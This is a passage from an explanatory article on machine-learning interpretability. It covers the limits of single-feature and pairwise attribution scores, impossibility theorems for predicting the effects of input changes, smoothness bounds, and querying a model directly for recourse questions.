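plus terms for constants and for whatever the internal features fail to capture. W is a fixed matrix of the head. Multiplying two sums produces only pairs, so there are no three-way effects to hide.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their earlier method had shown that the model predicted "Sally" by copying the earlier "Sally", but not why its attention heads attended to that word. The pairwise terms suggested that the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When they suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

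This experiment supports the explanation of that step, but a position can also receive attention because the scores of other positions are low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the terms responsible. A whole network also combines many such steps, so its output can contain interactions among any number of features.

Others have looked for interactions among internal features or single neurons. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of two or three features to a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding internal features. The strength of the learned pairs had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features occurred together, so the products capture more than common combinations. However, they describe what the activations contain and need not match the operations that produced those activations.

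*Perturbation Probing* (2026) disabled pairs of influential neurons in two small language models and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The total of these interactions on each prompt correlated only weakly with the shortfall in the single-neuron scores (0.20 and 0.18), so the paper keeps its ranking of single neurons. With only 16 prompts, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so pairs may matter more than this test suggests.

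### How much do pairs capture in practice?

Like an average, a table of pairwise scores is an incomplete summary, but it can still answer questions about the model if most of the model's behaviour comes from single features and pairs.

How much pairwise scores capture varies between tasks. In masking tests by Kang and colleagues, single-feature and pairwise terms explained 90% of the variation on short film reviews, but only 59% on questions that require facts from several articles. It can also vary within a network. Butler and colleagues studied attention heads on history questions and found that heads in the early layers contributed largely independently, but interactions became more important in later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer.

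A high percentage of explained variation doesn't rule out interactions among three or more features. If each feature of x₁x₂x₃ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best-fitting sum of single and pairwise terms explains 6/7 of the variation, or 86%, although the model is purely a three-way product. The share falls to 48% for a product of five features and to 5% for a product of ten, such as a model that reacts only when ten particular words occur together.

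## Can these scores predict what the model would do if an input changed?

A feature's attribution can be no better than a random guess at predicting whether raising that feature would raise the model's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for Integrated Gradients (IG), Shapley values and other methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that when two models are added together, their attributions add up too. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan can't safely conclude from a positive attribution for income that a slightly higher income would have raised the score. Readers may draw a similar conclusion from a pairwise table, that raising two features together brings an extra gain if their interaction is positive, but this proof is about single features.

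### A hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the model's output rises or falls when feature j changes by a small amount, at most δ, and all other features stay the same. They treat this as a test between two hypotheses. Someone who sees the attribution scores, but not the model, applies a rule that answers "rises" or "falls". The rule can be arbitrarily complicated and can involve chance.

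The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rises" when the output does rise. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the output does fall. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. A person who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. According to the theorem, every rule satisfies

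specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than ignoring them.

### Same score, opposite slopes

The idea of the proof fits into one dimension. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −1. A rule that predicts "rises" with probability p when the score is 1 does so for both functions, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

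Knowing the other features' scores does not help predict how the output responds to a change in feature j. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a model uses only one feature, a complete method that gives unused features a score of zero must score that feature as the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. If the method is also linear, the same rule applies to each feature's function in an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions. For any list of scores, we can therefore build an additive model that produces the list and still choose whether its output rises or falls as feature j increases near the input.

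This construction needs two assumptions. First, the set of possible models must be rich enough for a function to change its behaviour near the input and compensate elsewhere so that the score stays the same. A small ReLU network is rich enough, since its output can rise steadily to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then fall to 1 at x = 1. In a linear model, the score determines the slope, which is always the score divided by the distance from the baseline. Second, the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if there are many, must lie outside the small neighbourhood around the input. If the only baseline were inside it and the function were a straight line there, the score would again determine the slope.

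The theorem also matters for recourse (finding a change to the input that would improve the decision) and for detecting spurious features, which the model uses but should not. The function x − x² has a score of zero at x = 1, but its slope there is −1, so a zero score does not show that the model ignores the feature. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists this mistaken inference among common misreadings, along with the belief that a classifier is fair if a protected characteristic gets a score of zero.

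### How often is the sign wrong?

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. For some models of the form axⁿ − x, the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

Two members of this family show where such rates come from, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0. For x² − x, the score is negative throughout this range, but the slope, 2x − 1, is positive above ½, so the signs disagree for half of the inputs. For 2x² − x, the score is negative below ½ and the slope is positive above ¼, so the signs disagree for a quarter of the inputs. The rate is lower for some other members of the family, such as 4x² − x, where the signs disagree for an eighth of the inputs.

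The proof assumes that the average output over the baselines is zero, which is true for a single baseline at 0 but not in general. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output of 2x² − x is 1/6, and the signs disagree for 38% of inputs instead of 25%. These are simple curves, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often the sign is wrong for a trained network.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested five attribution methods, none of which scores pairs of features, on networks trained on tables and images. The tasks were recourse and identifying spurious features. Two of the methods were IG and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The theorem does not cover the other three, because their scores need not add up to the change in output. These were plain gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a simple model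 to the network's outputs around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined the task, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

### Does a pairwise table escape?

Integrated Hessians (IH) does not distinguish the models in the proof either, although it produces more numbers than IG and could in principle distinguish models that IG cannot. In an additive model, including one that depends on a single feature, IH puts each feature's IG score in that feature's diagonal entry and zeros everywhere else. The functions f and g above have the same IG score, so they also have the same IH table.

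The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns single-feature scores. The counterexamples in their proof are additive, so we can infer that the same bound applies to any rule that uses the full IH table to decide whether the output rises or falls.

One might still hope that the table answers questions about pairs, such as whether raising x₂ strengthens or weakens the effect of raising x₁. We can test this by putting the product x₁x₂ into the functions f and g. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0):

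| | x₁x₂ | 3x₁x₂ − 2(x₁x₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry of the IH table | ¼ | ¼ |
| Pure interaction | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one feature 10% higher | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Output with both features 10% higher | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Interaction between the two increases | +0.01 | −0.06 |

The IH tables agree because IH divides x₁x₂ and (x₁x₂)² in the same proportions. In the first model, each increase raises the output, and the two together raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the second, each increase lowers the output, and the two together lower it by more than the sum of their separate effects. No rule based only on the IH table can distinguish the two models, so the bound on sensitivity and specificity also holds for this question about pairs.

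Switching to another pairwise method does not help. Both models also output zero at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), so all the Shapley interaction indices give them identical scores. Sum of Powers and Meta-IG, which avoid IH's leakage, also give the two models identical scores.

### Would more explanations help?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask the broader question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's predictions on other inputs. They start from a set of models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction at one input rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if there is a positive probability that, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of predictions that was still possible before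 the explanation.

By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, or any polynomial. One can change the function in a tiny region around the input to produce any gradient, without affecting its values at the sampled points. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. This holds even if the user knows that the model is additive, as long as each feature's function can be a tree of any depth. Shapley values recover the parts of an additive model exactly, but only their values at the input in question, and a deep tree can give different values next to it.

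Pairwise Shapley scores cannot improve on this for additive models, since they are zero for every model in the set. A similar argument applies to IH on smooth functions of two or more features. The IH table depends only on derivatives along the line from baseline to input, and randomly sampled points almost never lie on that line. We can keep one model's behaviour in a thin tube around the line and give the function any values we like at the sampled points without changing the table.

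Günther and colleagues also prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Collecting explanations for a thousand loan applicants would not change the conclusion, because a sufficiently flexible function can match all of them and still have any values elsewhere.

This standard is demanding because an explanation meets it only by ruling something out with certainty. People who expect most models to be fairly smooth could reasonably treat a positive score as weak evidence of a positive slope. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work, and their theorems cover only tabular data. But their results do show that the score provides this evidence only when combined with the expectation of smoothness.

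*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently, so it concerns the choice among several trained models, which is a different problem from the one Bilodeau and colleagues describe. The functions f and g above require neither correlated features nor retraining, so removing correlations from the data would not solve Bilodeau and colleagues' problem.

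### Scores that answer another question

Defenders of attribution can reply that IG is meant to divide the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, not to predict the effect of small changes to the input. In the example, it correctly assigns the whole difference of 1 to the only feature. Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation summarises a complicated function as an average summarises a dataset, and people don't reject averages because they fail to show whether the data are skewed. They recommend stating which question each method answers.

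If a model has no interactions among three or more features, the pure effects of single features and pairs exactly predict its output whenever each feature is at either its input value or its baseline value. For x₁x₂, they predict that setting x₂ back to its baseline of zero removes the whole output. The IH table is less suitable for such predictions, because its diagonal entry for x₁ suggests that ¼ of the output would remain.

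This defence justifies the methods but not many of the ways people use them. Günther and colleagues note that a doctor may read a patient's scores as a guide to what would happen if a highlighted feature changed. Janizek and colleagues present a pairwise score as an explanation of how one feature's value affects another's importance, which readers can easily take as a prediction about other values. Bordt and colleagues point out that attribution methods often disagree, so they cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance. A user who wants to know how the model's output responds to a small change in a feature should therefore measure that slope directly.

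Changing the axioms does not necessarily help either. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and keep only linearity. They define scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other models from these functions. In one version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. For a model that uses only one feature, this score is the model's output, so x and 3x − 2x² still both score 1 at x = 1.

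### What smoothness can restore

The example works because g bends enough to rise above 1 and come back down. If we know a limit on how much a function bends, its score does restrict its slope. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make this precise for smooth models. Under any complete and linear method that ignores unused features, each feature's score is its slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the model's outputs cause only small changes in the scores, the largest second derivatives limit the size of the remainder.

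For IG, if the slope in feature i changes at a rate of at most B along the path from the baseline to the input, the slope at the input differs from the average slope along the path by at most B/2. If the feature has moved by 1 and its score is 1, the average slope is 1, so B = 1 guarantees a slope at the input between ½ and 1½. For g, B is 4, which allows any slope from −1 to 3, and the actual slope is −1.

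Interactions contribute to B because the other features move along the path too. For IH, the relevant quantity is how fast the mixed derivative changes. If it changes at a rate of at most C along the path, then

| 4Γᵢⱼ / [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)] − ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x) | ≤ 5C/9

This follows from the weights −u ln u in the IH formula, which integrate to ¼. A large pairwise score can therefore guarantee the sign of the local interaction, but only if we also know a bound on the third derivatives.

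Such limits can be too loose to be useful, even for a very small network. For one SoftPlus unit with β = 10, applied to x₁ + x₂ − 1, B is 5 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). This guarantees only that the slope lies within 2.5 of its average, although the slope of this unit is always between 0 and 1.

Günther and colleagues reach the same general conclusion for other kinds of model. Gradients become informative when how fast they can change has a known limit, and Shapley values become informative for trees of limited depth. But "informative" is a weak guarantee. The proof for trees uses samples large enough to put a point in every leaf, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves.

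They also identify explanations that are informative without such limits. If the explanation is the nearest input that receives a different decision, every closer input must receive the same decision as the original, so the explanation describes a whole region instead of one point. In practice, search programs usually return a nearby input with a different decision but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest, so we can't infer the decision for every closer input.

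Scores from many inputs can support a conclusion about the whole model if the inputs are chosen well. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, studied the common practice of dropping features whose Shapley values are small on average. They built a model on ring-shaped data. The model depends on a feature whose Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring, because the model's outputs off the ring, where no data occur, cancel the feature's effect in the score.

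Their remedy is to compute the scores on every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur in the data. If a feature's Shapley value is zero everywhere on this extended set, the model does not depend on the feature there. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data separately before computing the scores. A small average score on the shuffled data guarantees that the feature has little overall impact on the predictions, but it may still have a large effect for a particular applicant.

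Similarly for IH, if the model is smooth and Γᵢⱼ is zero at every input in a box that contains the baseline, then the two features do not interact anywhere in that box. This is because differentiating the score twice along each line from the baseline recovers the mixed derivative, which must therefore be zero throughout the box. A zero at only one input is not enough to show this, since it could be a coincidence, as in the earlier examples.

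### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing the model on it. For example, to find out whether a 5% higher income would raise an applicant's score, one can run the model once more with that income. This gives the exact answer and requires no assumptions about completeness, smoothness or baselines.

Questions about a range of changes take more evaluations. For example, 185 evaluations are enough to estimate how often a random change in income, within some range, would reverse the decision. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the estimate will be within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. Sampling can still miss a narrow range of incomes where the model behaves differently, but it limits how much of the whole range such exceptions could cover.

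For a pair of features, the four-term formula also works around the input itself:

f(both changed) − f(first changed) − f(second changed) + f(input)

For the second model in the table above, this calculation gives −0.06 for two increases of 10%, which none of the pairwise attribution scores showed. The calculation takes three evaluations in addition to the original prediction. Testing one chosen change in each of 20 features, along with all 190 pairs, takes 211 evaluations in total. For 1,000 features, it takes about 500,000.

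Random sampling requires more evaluations. Estimating how often joint changes reverse the decision for all 190 pairs, with the same precision and 95% confidence in all the estimates together, takes 447 evaluations per pair. That makes about 85,000, compared with 6,700 for the 20 features taken one at a time. Direct querying therefore takes few evaluations to check a particular pair, but many to find which of many pairs matter.

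*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses single-feature scores to select five words of a clinical note, then evaluates the model on all 32 combinations of those words. For two words already suspected of triggering a decision, it also tests a shortcut that needs only four evaluations: both words, each word alone, and neither. In 98 to 100% of cases, the sign of the interaction correctly showed whether the words were redundant or had to occur together.

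That shortcut tests the two words with the rest of the text removed, so it does not always predict their effect in the full text. For example, in the majority vote of three features, a pair's interaction changes sign when the third feature is switched on. The four evaluations should therefore keep a note's other words in place when the goal is to predict the effect of editing that note. The initial selection can also miss words that matter only together, as in the exclusive-or example.

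The output scale can also affect the answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% with neither word, 90% with either one alone and 98.8% with both. The interaction is −0.31 in probability, which suggests redundancy. In log-odds it is zero, because each word multiplies the odds by nine whether or not the other is present. In the clinical test, log-odds worked better for finding redundant words, and probabilities for finding words that had to occur together.

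Direct queries also require access to the model. A bank or an auditor can run thousands of altered applications through it, but a rejected applicant usually receives only the decision and perhaps an explanation. Günther and colleagues suggest giving applicants additional information with the explanation, such as how stable the decision is for inputs close to theirs. For an interaction, the bank could report the model's predictions when each of the two features changes alone by a realistic amount and when both change together.
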